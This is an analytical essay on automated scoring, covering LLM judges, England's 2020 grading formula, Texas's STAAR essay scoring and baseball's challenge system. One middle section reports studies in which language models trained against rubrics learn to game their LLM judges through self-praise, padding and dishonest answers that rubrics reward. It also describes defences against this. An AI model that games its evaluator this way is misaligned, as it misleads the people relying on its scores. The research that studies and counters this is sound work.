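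Changing the scoring model can alter both the scores and the ranking. In an earlier study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave research reports by an OpenAI system an average of 0.70 and reports by a Google system 0.69. When Rao and Callison-Burch used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same rubrics, the OpenAI system got 0.62 and the Google system again got 0.69. The two studies also used different software, so the new model may not be the only cause. But a society that switched models from one year's prize to the next would have trouble comparing the winners' scores.

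Good results on one task don't guarantee good results on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places in the rankings between benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks.

### Whether people are the right standard

Most of these results depend on treating human scores as correct, but human scores are noisy and sometimes biased, so a model that disagrees with them might be right.

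Noise in human scores limits how closely any scorer can agree with them. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, even a perfect predictor of the average human opinion would correlate at only about 0.60 with one person's scores for linguistic acceptability. This noise explains why all the correlations are low, but not why the models reached only 0.21 when people, who faced the same limit, reached 0.36.

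Bias is a more serious problem because a scorer can agree more closely with people by copying their biases, which would count as success on the usual tests.

Irrelevant information can also influence people's ratings of AI systems. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who saw the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who saw the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of what people produced with the model.

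The researchers measured that quality with GPT-5, so their case against human ratings depends partly on an automated scorer. They had checked GPT-5 against human raters, and its scores correlated with the raters' scores about as well as those correlated with each other. The participants were also giving general impressions of a tool they had read about. The result is weaker evidence about experts who score anonymous work against a rubric, because they don't see such a description.

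Whether human scores are the right target depends on the criterion. If "clearly written" means that the society's members can follow the essay, their reactions largely define success, and a model whose scores differ from most of theirs is wrong. If the question is whether the census boundary moved, the registers matter more than anyone's opinion. Originality is in between, because a judge needs to know what earlier historians wrote and also decide how much a new idea is worth.

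Organisers can also test a judge on cases with an obvious answer. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim gave each model 30 invented examples, half clearly good and half clearly bad, and found that two of the models were passing answers that consisted of follow-up questions. The history society could take a sound essay, change the dates in its quotations from the registers, give the judge the originals and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the judge is unreliable, however well it agrees with people. Passing the test wouldn't show that the judge takes off the right amount when an essay rejects the question.

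## What predictable scoring is worth and how it is exploited

The history society could test an automated scorer hundreds of times by altering the dates in an essay. It could hardly do this with its nine judges, who would remember the essay and soon guess the purpose of the test. Easy testing is one advantage of predictable scoring, but "predictable" has several meanings, and each advantage depends on a different meaning.

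A scorer is repeatable if the same work gets the same score every time, foreseeable if people can anticipate the score, and uniform if similar work gets similar scores. Suppose a program divides the number of letters in an essay by 11 and uses the remainder as the score. It is repeatable, but adding one seven-letter word can change a 2 to a 9, and only someone who knows the rule can foresee either score. A good human panel is less repeatable but more foreseeable, since someone who writes an excellent essay can expect a high score without knowing whether it will be an 8 or a 9.

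### Why people want predictable scores

Predictable scoring matters most to people who must act before they are scored. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, whereas a court decides the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, when it later applies the standard to what somebody did. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for those who later judge them.

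Suppose a detailed rubric takes the society 60 hours to write and half an hour per essay to apply. An instruction to "reward the best history" takes 2 hours to write, but the judges need an hour and a half per essay to work out what it means. The rubric saves time overall if there are more than 58 entries. If the vague instruction also makes each entrant spend an extra hour guessing what the judges want, the rubric saves time overall with more than 29 entries.

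Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires. An entrant who knows that the limit is 5,000 words will cut a table to meet it, while one who knows only that essays should be "of reasonable length" has to guess. Clear rules help when the organisers know what they want, but they help less with originality, because an entrant who plans every paragraph around the score sheet may never write a dissenting essay.

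An LLM judge can apply a vague instruction in seconds, so judging by a standard takes much less work. Entrants still can't predict the result unless they can run the same judge on their drafts, but then they can also keep revising until the score goes up.

Equal treatment requires uniform scoring. If two entrants submit equally good essays to different human judges, and each judge's noise has a variance of 2, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. A formula gives both essays the same score if they match on the features it measures. This is fair only if those are the features that should count.

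Repeatability makes errors easier to find. Quinn needed more than 1,500 teachers to test for bias against a name, and the result was still imprecise. With a perfectly repeatable scorer, the society can change the name on an essay, score it again and know that any difference comes from the name. Some LLM judges vary between runs, so each version of the essay needs several runs. If the society finds a mistake, it can rescore every entry the same afternoon, provided it has kept the program, the prompt and the exact version of the model.

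Finally, nobody can bribe a formula to change one score. This doesn't require predictability, since nobody can bribe a fair lottery either, but proving that nobody tampered with the result does require repeatability. A losing entrant who doubts the winner's 8 can ask an outsider to rerun the scorer, while the only way to check a human judge's 8 is to ask for another opinion.

### Following a rule when it errs

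These benefits mostly disappear if evaluators drop the rule whenever they think it gives the wrong answer. Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds just as the restaurant's ban on dogs excludes guide dogs.

Schauer thinks people often overstate the arguments from certainty and predictability, and he relies more on the idea that rules allocate power. On this view, the question is whether we want a particular official, given their abilities and motives, to decide who is responsible enough to drive. In *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, a comment on Schauer's article, Gavison (1991) agrees that limiting power is an important function of rules.

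A rule that is sometimes wrong can still be worth following. Suppose the society's sheet gives the wrong result in 5 of 100 decisions. Judges who may overrule it correct 4 of those errors but also overturn 10 of the 95 correct results, which leaves 11 errors instead of 5. Letting them overrule the sheet reduces errors only if they overturn fewer than 4 correct results. The society can know these figures without knowing which five decisions the sheet will get wrong.

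Schauer also describes a compromise in which officials make the best decision in each case but count the value of having a rule as one consideration. Many judges would probably say they already do this. The problem is that the people whose judgement the rule was supposed to restrain then decide when the restraint is worth having. For example, a judge who overrates essays that prove everyone wrong may also underrate the harm of ignoring the scoring sheet.

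The person who makes a rule and the person who applies it can reasonably disagree about whether to follow it, which Schauer calls the dilemma of authority. The society's committee has good reason to want every judge to follow the sheet, but a judge who has checked the parish registers and is confident that the sheet is wrong about this essay has good reason to depart from it. The calculation above favours the committee's position as long as the committee can't tell that judge apart from the others.

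### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, England used a predictable scorer to grade a whole year of school leavers. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel A levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. It expected the teachers' grades to be too generous, so in larger classes it kept only the ranking and calculated how many pupils should get each grade.

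Let *C* be the share of the school's pupils who got a particular grade in recent years. Let *q* be the share of this year's class that we would expect to get it, given the pupils' earlier exam results and the national pattern, and let *p* be the same prediction for the school's previous pupils. Only some pupils have usable earlier results, and *r* is their share of the class. The formula for this year's share was

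$$P = C + r(q-p).$$

Suppose 20% of a school's past pupils got an A or better. Their earlier results predicted 20%, this year's predict 26%, and 90% of the class has usable results. The formula gives 20 + 0.9 × 6 = 25.4%, which is about 8 pupils in a class of 30. If the teacher recommended 12 for an A or better, the four ranked lowest among them drop to a B, however good their work is. (Later steps adjusted the results to keep the national totals close to those of earlier years.)

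At another school, nobody has had an A recently, and the new class's earlier results are similar to those of previous classes. *C* is then zero and *q* equals *p*, so even a brilliant pupil ranked top can't get an A. This pupil is in the same position as the writer of the dissenting essay, because the formula works for the usual case but can't identify exceptions.

Ofqual published the results on 13 August. The calculated grade was lower than the teacher's in 39.1% of cases, including about 3.5% where it was lower by two or more grades, and higher in 2.2%. Many pupils lost university places, some of them protested, and lawyers prepared challenges. The planned appeals gave pupils little chance to show that the formula had given them the wrong grade. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government withdrew the calculated grades and gave each pupil the teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was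 higher.

The teachers' grades also had a serious fault, which was that they were too high. In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades in England were an A or better. The formula would have produced 27.6%, while the final results, mostly the teachers' grades, came to 38.1%. This could happen even if the teachers were honest. If ten pupils each have a 60% chance of an A, a teacher who reports the most likely grade for each will report ten As, but the pupils would get about six in an exam.

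Because nobody sat the exams, we can't tell which method was more accurate for individuals. The formula produced grade totals much closer to a normal year's. It used the teachers' rankings, so within a large class the two methods differed mainly in how many pupils they gave each grade. The teachers knew things about individual pupils that weren't in the school's past results, but they couldn't compare those pupils with pupils at other schools.

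Ofqual applied the same formula to every large class, but two pupils who had done identical work could get different grades because their schools had different past results. It used teachers' grades for classes of up to five and gave them partial weight in classes of up to about 15, because past results are a poor guide when there are only a few pupils. Private schools tend to have more small classes, which is probably part of the reason their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points that year, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

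A shared formula also makes errors more likely to occur together. Suppose 100,000 pupils each have a 5% chance of a wrong grade. If the errors are independent, about 5,000 pupils get a wrong grade, give or take 140. If every grade depends on one formula that has a 5% chance of failing, the expected number is still 5,000, but either all the pupils get a wrong grade or none do. A failure on that scale is easier to notice. England reversed the calculated grades in four days, whereas some pupils misjudged by individual examiners in an ordinary year never find out.

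Using the same scorer everywhere also means that an essay it misjudges gets no second chance. If three societies with independent judges each have a 30% chance of overlooking the dissenting essay's merits, the chance that all three overlook them is under 3%. If all three use the same automated scorer, with the same 30% chance of overlooking them, the chance remains 30%.

### Nonsense essays

Ofqual's formula left individual pupils little to exploit, because it ignored their work. Most automated scorers do assess the work, and people can tailor what they submit to a fixed scoring method. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of MIT's writing programme, built a program called BABEL with a group of students. It took up to three keywords and produced grammatical but meaningless essays full of long words. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that a commercial scorer had given one of these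 essays, about privacy, 5.4 out of 6.

The scorer had learned that long words and complex sentences go along with good marks, which is true when pupils are trying to write well. BABEL broke this correlation by generating essays that had these features but made no sense. Researchers at ETS, the testing company behind the GRE, later developed a way to flag BABEL essays, and the company also used human readers for GRE essays. An LLM judge would probably recognise such an essay as nonsense, so we can learn little from Perelman's result about the weaknesses of current systems.

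Agreement with human markers on ordinary work can't establish that a scorer is safe to use, because entrants may search for its errors. If a judge wrongly passes one bad answer in 20, an entrant who submits one bad answer has a 5% chance of benefiting. With the same judge, someone who can try 50 different bad answers has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes, if the errors are independent, and can then submit that one.

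### Training a model against a rubric

Developers now run this kind of search on purpose. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, a language model writes several answers to a question, an LLM judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is meant to produce better answers, but it can lead to reward hacking, in which the model's answers satisfy the scoring rule without being better.

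*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model will find known faults planted in a judge. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions and on instruction following, each time with a bonus for one of four such features.

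The model exploited the preference in six of the eight runs, starting as early as training step 68 and as late as step 478. It took longer to exploit a feature that was associated with bad answers early in training than one associated with good answers. The researchers measured this association with an odds ratio. For example, if 10 of 50 good answers and 16 of 50 bad answers contain self-praise, the odds are 10/40, or 0.25, for good answers and 16/34, or 0.47, for bad ones. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.47, or 0.53, and a ratio below 1 means that self-praise is more common in bad answers.

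On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8. Normal training raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With the bonus, the judge's scores kept rising even as the answers became worse than the untrained model's.

Real judges have faults that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers took the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

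With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and didn't rise during training. The judges made similar kinds of mistake, but the stronger one made far fewer. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, filled in something the answer had left unsaid, or gave credit for being on the right topic.

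A better judge doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the model trained on medical questions under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

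This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in a good answer, but they can't list every way of being misleading or long-winded. A model can therefore gain points by adding material and lose few for the errors that come with it. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The panel's overall preferences are also automated judgements, though Mahmoud and colleagues found that its verdicts on individual rubric items agreed with human experts' verdicts about as well as experts agree with one another.

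Despite these results, incomplete rubrics can be useful for training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty scoring in reinforcement learning, describes an experiment in which reversing the rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving items out did much less damage. The essay prize's rubric also leaves items out, so entrants would probably learn to write better essays from it until they ran out of honest improvements that would raise their scores.

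### Rubrics that punish honesty

The dissenting essay scores badly because it rejects a false premise. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models write rubrics that penalise responses for the same reason. They collected questions that press for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so the honest response is to explain why the evidence doesn't support one.

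In one example, the task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for answering 0.0%, reasoning that no trials meant no probability. An answer that followed this reasoning scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, explaining that the evidence gave no such number, scored 36.

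Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Another model then read each rubric and tried to write a dishonest answer that would score at least as well as the honest one. It succeeded on 8% of tasks with rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and 26% with rubrics by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, its success rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rate for all three models tested this way, but two of the reductions could have been due to chance.

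Rubrics that closely followed the researchers' list of permitted and forbidden claims did not fail on any of the 45. This shows that a rubric can resist the attack when its author already knows which claims to forbid. Writing a rubric before any essays have been submitted is much harder.

The rates also depend on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same answers, written to exploit 45 rubrics, against the list. The success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models flagged 15 answers in common, so the existence of the problem is well supported, but its size is uncertain.

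### Repairs and resistance

One remedy is to look for flaws in a rubric and fix them before anyone exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that satisfies every item, and a judge confirms that the answer is bad. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer fails, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names the capital of France will pass one that names Paris but puts it in Asia, so the revision adds a check for this kind of error.

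The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The original rubrics picked the better answer 70.1% of the time and the repaired ones 77.1%, so the repairs removed a little under a quarter of the errors. The number of items per rubric hardly changed. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer, accuracy was only 71.7%, which suggests that writing the bad answer and observing the result makes the repairs more effective.

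Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. They kept their lead when the evaluation corrected for length and formatting, two common ways to impress a judge without improving the content. This suggests less reward hacking, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't track how often the models exploited the rubric during training.

The history society could try this by hand, asking a member to write the worst essay that would still score 8 on every line and then checking which line should have given it a low score. This would expose loopholes that let bad essays score well. To find the opposite fault, the society would also need someone to write an excellent essay that scores badly.

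Some scorers resist crude manipulation quite well. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open model, to mark short answers to school science questions. They replaced the pupils' answers with fixed texts that contained no science, including direct attempts to influence the model. The model rejected over 90% of these replacements.

That is reassuring for a school test with one attempt, though nobody had adapted these texts to exploit this grader's weaknesses. The grader also often gave partial credit to answers that human markers had called irrelevant. It became less accurate when the researchers replaced words in pupils' answers with synonyms, although some of the replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar. A pupil with a vague, on-topic answer might therefore gain more than one who tries to manipulate the grader, and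 an honest pupil might lose marks for an unusual choice of words.

Developers can also look for exploitation after it starts. Wang and colleagues built an automated investigator that compared a model's early and late answers without access to the judge's planted preference. It found the exploitation in all six runs where it had occurred and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. The comparison included no other runs, so it doesn't measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm.

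### Who controls the scorer

An automated scorer removes the judge someone could bribe in each case, but people still decide how it works. This fits Schauer's view that a rule moves power from the people who apply it to the people who write it. The risk of capture moves with that power to whoever writes the rubric, chooses the model or controls the updates.

The essay prize shows that the writer of a rubric may need only a small adjustment to change the result. Lowering the weight of the fourth line from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough to make the dissenting essay beat its rival. A committee member could defend either weight, and nobody could infer a motive from the choice. A member who had already seen the entries could therefore use the weight to pick the winner.

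Choosing a model can work the same way. When two entries are close, three models may well disagree about which is better. If each were equally likely to favour either entry, independently of the others, someone who saw the results before choosing a model would find one that favoured a friend's entry 87.5% of the time. Real models' scores tend to agree, so the true figure would be lower. But Qin and colleagues' results changed from 33% to 76% when they replaced only the checking model, which suggests that the choice can matter a great deal.

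Updates are harder to notice, because the rubric looks the same before and after. A supplier could change how its model treats long essays, for commercial reasons or by accident, and every organisation that uses the model would start to favour different work. The society could detect this by rescoring a fixed set of old essays after each update. It would also need a way to refuse the update or go back to the earlier version.

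Corruption at this level can be more profitable than bribing a judge. In the earlier example, a dishonest score was worth £600 to the judge on average, against a loss of £20,000 if caught. Suppose one change to a shared scorer has the same effect on 50 prizes for the same buyer. The expected gain rises to £30,000, so unless the penalty also grows, cheating is profitable even if discovery is certain.

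On the other hand, automated scoring has fewer points to guard against corruption. A bribed judge can claim that every score was a sincere opinion, while a corrupt designer has to leave evidence, such as a weight, a prompt or a version number. Organisers can settle all of these before entries arrive and have an outsider confirm that the published results follow from them. The outsider could still miss a bias built into the rubric from the start. Ofqual's rule for small classes had an ordinary statistical justification but helped private schools, and a designer who wanted to help them could have given the same justification.

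### The dilemma of secrecy

Organisers may want to keep a scorer's criteria secret so that entrants can't exploit them. Entrants who don't know that footnotes count can't add them just to gain points, but they also can't object that footnotes are a poor measure of scholarship, or show that the scorer miscounted. In Kaplow's terms, a secret rubric takes as much work to write as a rule, but doesn't help anyone else decide what to do.

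A secret rubric can also leak to only some entrants. If 20 people know the rubric and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. The few entrants who see it then have an advantage that the others don't know about. Publishing the rubric lets everyone exploit it, which at least makes the exploitation visible, although entrants who can afford coaching will still do better at it.

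In Wang and colleagues' training experiments, the model learned to exploit the planted preferences from its scores alone. A secret rubric therefore gives little protection when people can submit many versions and see the score each time. Secrecy works better for a yearly prize with one entry per person, or when the organisers limit the number of attempts and report only a broad grade.

Organisers can also publish every criterion but leave open which ones will count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried this in training by removing a random part of the rubric at each step. In one experiment on science questions, they used a stronger model to check the quality of the answers. When they trained with the full rubric, quality ended 21.5 points below its peak, compared with 16.4 points when they removed about half the items at each step.

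Overlapping items weaken this method. If three items reward nearly the same thing and each has an even chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them usually still raises the score. Removing them as a group stops the trick from working half the time, and the researchers found that this worked better. Random removal suits training because a model goes through hundreds of draws and the luck averages out. It suits a prize less well, because there is only one draw, and an entrant whose best quality was not counted that year would have good reason to complain.

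A better compromise for a prize is to fix the rubric and weights in advance but publish them only with the results. The society could leave a sealed copy with a solicitor before the competition opens. Entrants couldn't tailor their work to the details, the committee couldn't adjust them after seeing the entries, and losers could check their scores. The society would have to tell entrants the general aim in advance so they knew what the prize was for. It would also need a new rubric each year, since the next entrants could read the old one.

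England's 2020 grades show how organisers can get the timing wrong. Before schools submitted their grades and rankings in June, Ofqual had a reason to be careful with details that might have influenced the submissions. That reason ended with the deadline, but Ofqual released the full formula only on results day, two months later. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts to advise on the method, but they declined to sign the non-disclosure agreement Ofqual required. Outside statisticians who studied the formula in August quickly pointed out that it favoured small classes. If Ofqual had published it in June, they could have done so while there was still time to change it.

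## Ways to divide the work between people and machines

England's teachers ranked their pupils before Ofqual's formula ran, but they could do very little afterwards about a grade that looked wrong. Other organisations bring people in at different points. In Texas, a program scores most written answers on the state's reading tests, and people score those where the program's confidence is lowest. In baseball, an umpire calls every pitch and players can appeal to a camera system. Organisers can also have a program recommend a score that a person may change, or have people write and revise a rubric that a program applies.

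### Texas: people mark the uncertain answers

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) are school tests that affect pupils' progress and each school's A-to-F rating. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how a program scored the written answers on that spring's reading tests. The program was trained on human marks, and state officials distinguish it from generative AI such as ChatGPT. Two human markers would each give an essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling, for a total score out of 10. The program copies this with two models for ideas and two for conventions, with one model in each pair trained on the first marker's scores and the other on the second's.

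An essay that is blank, has fewer than nine words or mostly copies the test paper gets a zero, and no person reads it. About 10% of essays were scored this way. The program then picks roughly 10% of all answers at random for people to mark. It also sends them any answer with unusual features, such as many words that weren't in its training data, and any essay on which its two models' scores differ by more than a point. Finally, a separate formula predicts whether the program's score would match a person's, and people mark the tenth of answers least likely to match. They don't see the program's score, and their score replaces it.

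The agency used two versions of the program, one trained on earlier tests and one on that spring's answers, and a flag from either was enough to send an answer to a person. People scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers. Because the cutoff is a percentile, about the same share of answers would fall in the bottom tenth and go to people even if the program became less reliable on every answer.

The next table gives the average rates of exact agreement for the 16 short-answer questions.

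| | Program and final human score | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low-confidence answers | 72.5% | 78.9% |

On ordinary answers, the program matched people slightly better than they matched each other, though this slightly overstates the program's performance because experts had corrected some of the final scores. On the low-confidence answers, people did better than the program, so the formula was finding cases where a person could help. But people also disagreed more on these answers, so the formula is partly detecting answers that are hard to score, for which human scores are less reliable too.

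We can use these figures to estimate what the routing misses. The program's score differed from the human score on 12.9% of the random sample. Low-confidence answers made up about 18% of those left after the random draw, and the program differed from people on 27.5% of them, which accounts for about 5 of the 12.9 percentage points. Roughly 60% of the disagreements were therefore in answers that the program was more confident about, where its score was usually final.

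Essays allowed more disagreement between the program and human scorers. On the random sample, weighted kappa for ideas ranged from 0.86 to 0.92, well above the usual threshold of 0.70. Yet on a scale of 0 to 6, the program matched the human score exactly for only 49% to 59% of essays and was at least two points off for 7% to 13%. On low-confidence essays, kappa fell to between 0.51 and 0.76.

Because the formula predicts agreement with human marks, it also gives no basis for flagging an essay that the program and the typical marker both undervalue, as might happen to the dissenting essay. Using more human markers wouldn't fix this.

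### Asking Texas for a second reading

The program's first test round, in December 2023, led to a dispute over how many answers got a zero. The teachers' union Texas AFT reported in *staar test scores are low as we all knew they would be* that roughly 8 in 10 written answers on the English II exam got a zero in that round, compared with about a quarter in a spring round that only people scored. The agency replied that many of the December pupils were retaking a test they had failed. The two groups were too different for the comparison to settle the dispute.

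The random sample from spring 2024 allows a fairer comparison because people and the program scored the same essays. On the grade 10 essay, the program's average score for ideas was 2.91, slightly higher than the 2.80 people gave. However, this was a later test, and the company that supplies the program carried out the evaluation.

Schools have since requested many more second readings, which are always done by people. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 2,758 requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about 21% of those submitted.

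That figure is not the program's error rate, since schools choose the tests they think deserve a higher score. A second reading would also raise many scores even if the first had been fair. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the agency doesn't let a score fall on review, so the pupil in effect keeps the higher of two readings. If both readings are unbiased and their noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 2, the higher one is on average 0.8 points above the true score.

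The agency's preferred figure, that fewer than 0.5% of all written answers changed, isn't an error rate either, because schools submitted only about 2% of the 3.2 million tests for rereading, and nobody reread most of the others.

People mark only a little over a quarter of the answers, but they had originally given 42% of the scores that were later raised. So sending an answer to a person may not end the dispute. This doesn't mean people mark worse than the program, because the process deliberately gives them difficult answers.

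A school district that requests rescoring pays $50 for each test whose score stays the same. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) gives results for several districts near San Antonio. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City submitted 597 tests, and 144 scores changed. If it paid for all the others, the bill was $22,650, or about $157 per changed score. Northside submitted 60 tests from one school, and three scores rose. North East submitted none because it had decided that rescoring wouldn't improve its scores or school ratings. The pupil has the most to lose from a wrong score, but the district decides whether to request rescoring, and it may care more about a school's rating than about one child's result.

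When Dallas submitted tests from 59 pupils at one high school for rescoring in 2025, 22 received higher scores. Seven pupils went from failing English to passing, and some of them no longer had to take a remedial class.

For 2025–26, Texas added a rule based on the stakes instead of the program's confidence. If a pupil's reading score is within one point of the next performance level, the essay automatically gets another reading. In Northside, this affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. The rule directs human effort to essays where one point could change the pupil's level, and pupils don't need their district to pay. But it applies only to scores just below a boundary, so a pupil who is just above one because of a lenient reading doesn't get the same check. Marking every essay by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the agency.

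### Baseball: appeals to a camera

Umpires still call every pitch in Major League Baseball, but since the start of the 2026 season players have been able to challenge balls and strikes. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026) sets out the rules of the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and the player must do so immediately by tapping a cap or helmet. If the cameras show that the umpire was wrong, the call changes. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. Each team also has at least one challenge in each extra inning.

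Players challenged 10,557 ball-strike calls during the season and won 5,686 of the challenges, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. A mid-season table in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) showed a similar success rate, 53.3% of 4,452 challenges. Catchers, who watch the pitch from directly behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, while batters won 49% and pitchers 40%.

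The 54% success rate of challenges doesn't measure how often umpires are wrong overall, because players challenge few calls. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found that players were challenging only 2.6% of ball and strike calls. At those rates, players challenge 26 of every 1,000 calls and win 14. If the other 974 calls include 20 mistakes, the umpires' error rate is 3.4%, and if they include 60, it is 7.4%.

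The success rate mostly tells us how sure players want to be before they challenge. Let *p* be the probability that the umpire was wrong, *g* the value of changing the call and *v* the value of the challenge the team would lose by being wrong. Challenging is worthwhile when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*v*, which means

$$p > \frac{v}{g+v}.$$

Early in a game, keeping a challenge (*v*) may be worth as much as overturning the call (*g*), so a player should be more than 50% sure before challenging. By the ninth inning there is little reason to save a challenge, and if *v* drops to a quarter of *g*, a 20% chance of success is enough. The season's figures fit this well. Players made an average of 1,005 challenges in each of the first three innings and won 61% of them, but made 1,366 in the ninth and won only 40%.

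Many mistakes go uncorrected because nobody challenges them. Baseball Savant (2026) calculates how many runs catchers could have gained by challenging every wrong call that went against them while their team had a challenge left. The average catcher gained 40% of that total. The Arizona Daily Star (2026) describes a game in which Arizona's catcher didn't challenge a wrong call on a pitch that would have struck out Junior Caminero, who hit a later pitch for a three-run home run.

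Appeals also favour people who are good at appealing. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times without making a challenge. Freddie Freeman of the Dodgers wanted to contest a third strike in June but couldn't, because a teammate had just wasted the team's last challenge (Los Angeles Times, *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards*, 2026). Texas pupils similarly depend on their districts when they want to appeal.

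The cameras track every pitch, so the league could let them make every call. It prefers a mix of human and automated calls, citing minor-league tests that, as Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) reports, "revealed a clear preference" for the mix among fans, players and managers. Popularity is a legitimate reason in a sport that exists to entertain, but a weaker one when grading exams or deciding bail.

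### A new definition of a strike

The cameras need an exact strike zone to settle an appeal. The new zone is 17 inches wide, the same as home plate, and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter. The system checks where the ball is as it passes over the middle of the plate.

Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) explains that the edges of the old strike zone varied between umpires and even within a game, and that it was unclear whether the zone was a flat window or a solid shape. The site, which grades umpires, used to count only near-certain errors. It now uses the ABS zone, a change it calls "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". By its early estimates, dropping the margin for doubt adds 1.5 errors per 100 calls and the new zone adds about half an error more, so an umpire who called every pitch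 as before would appear about two percentage points less accurate.

Checked swings, where a batter starts to swing and tries to stop, are a similar case. Baseball's rules don't specify how far the bat can go. KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026) describes a trial that year in one minor league, for which officials had to choose a limit. They decided that the batter has swung if the bat turns more than 45 degrees. Some officials already suspect that this is too lenient, but changing the number for everyone is easier than persuading each umpire to be a little stricter.

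The trial offers a rough way to separate the effect of the definition from the effect of enforcing it. In the league where batters could appeal, the share of swings that missed fell from 25.3% to 24.1%. In another league, where umpires received the same 45-degree instruction but batters could not appeal, it fell from 23% to 22.9%. A clear definition may do little until someone can enforce it, though two leagues in one season are not enough to prove that.

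Umpires now call fewer strikes on pitches just outside the zone, but most of the drop came before the challenge system began. FanSided (2026) reports that these calls made up 2.3% of all pitches in 2022, 2.1% in 2023 and 2024, 1.6% in 2025 and 1.5% in the first third of 2026. The article attributes the early drop to umpires knowing that the cameras were coming. That is plausible, but any other change in 2025 to how the league trained or assessed umpires could have had the same effect.

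Walks, which batters earn after four balls, rose from 8.4% of plate appearances in 2025 to 9% by early July 2026. Two Arizona pitchers told the Arizona Daily Star that umpires now tend to call a close pitch a ball and leave it to the catcher to challenge. If they are right, allowing challenges has changed how umpires make the original calls, as well as correcting some of them. The new zone could also explain some of the extra walks.

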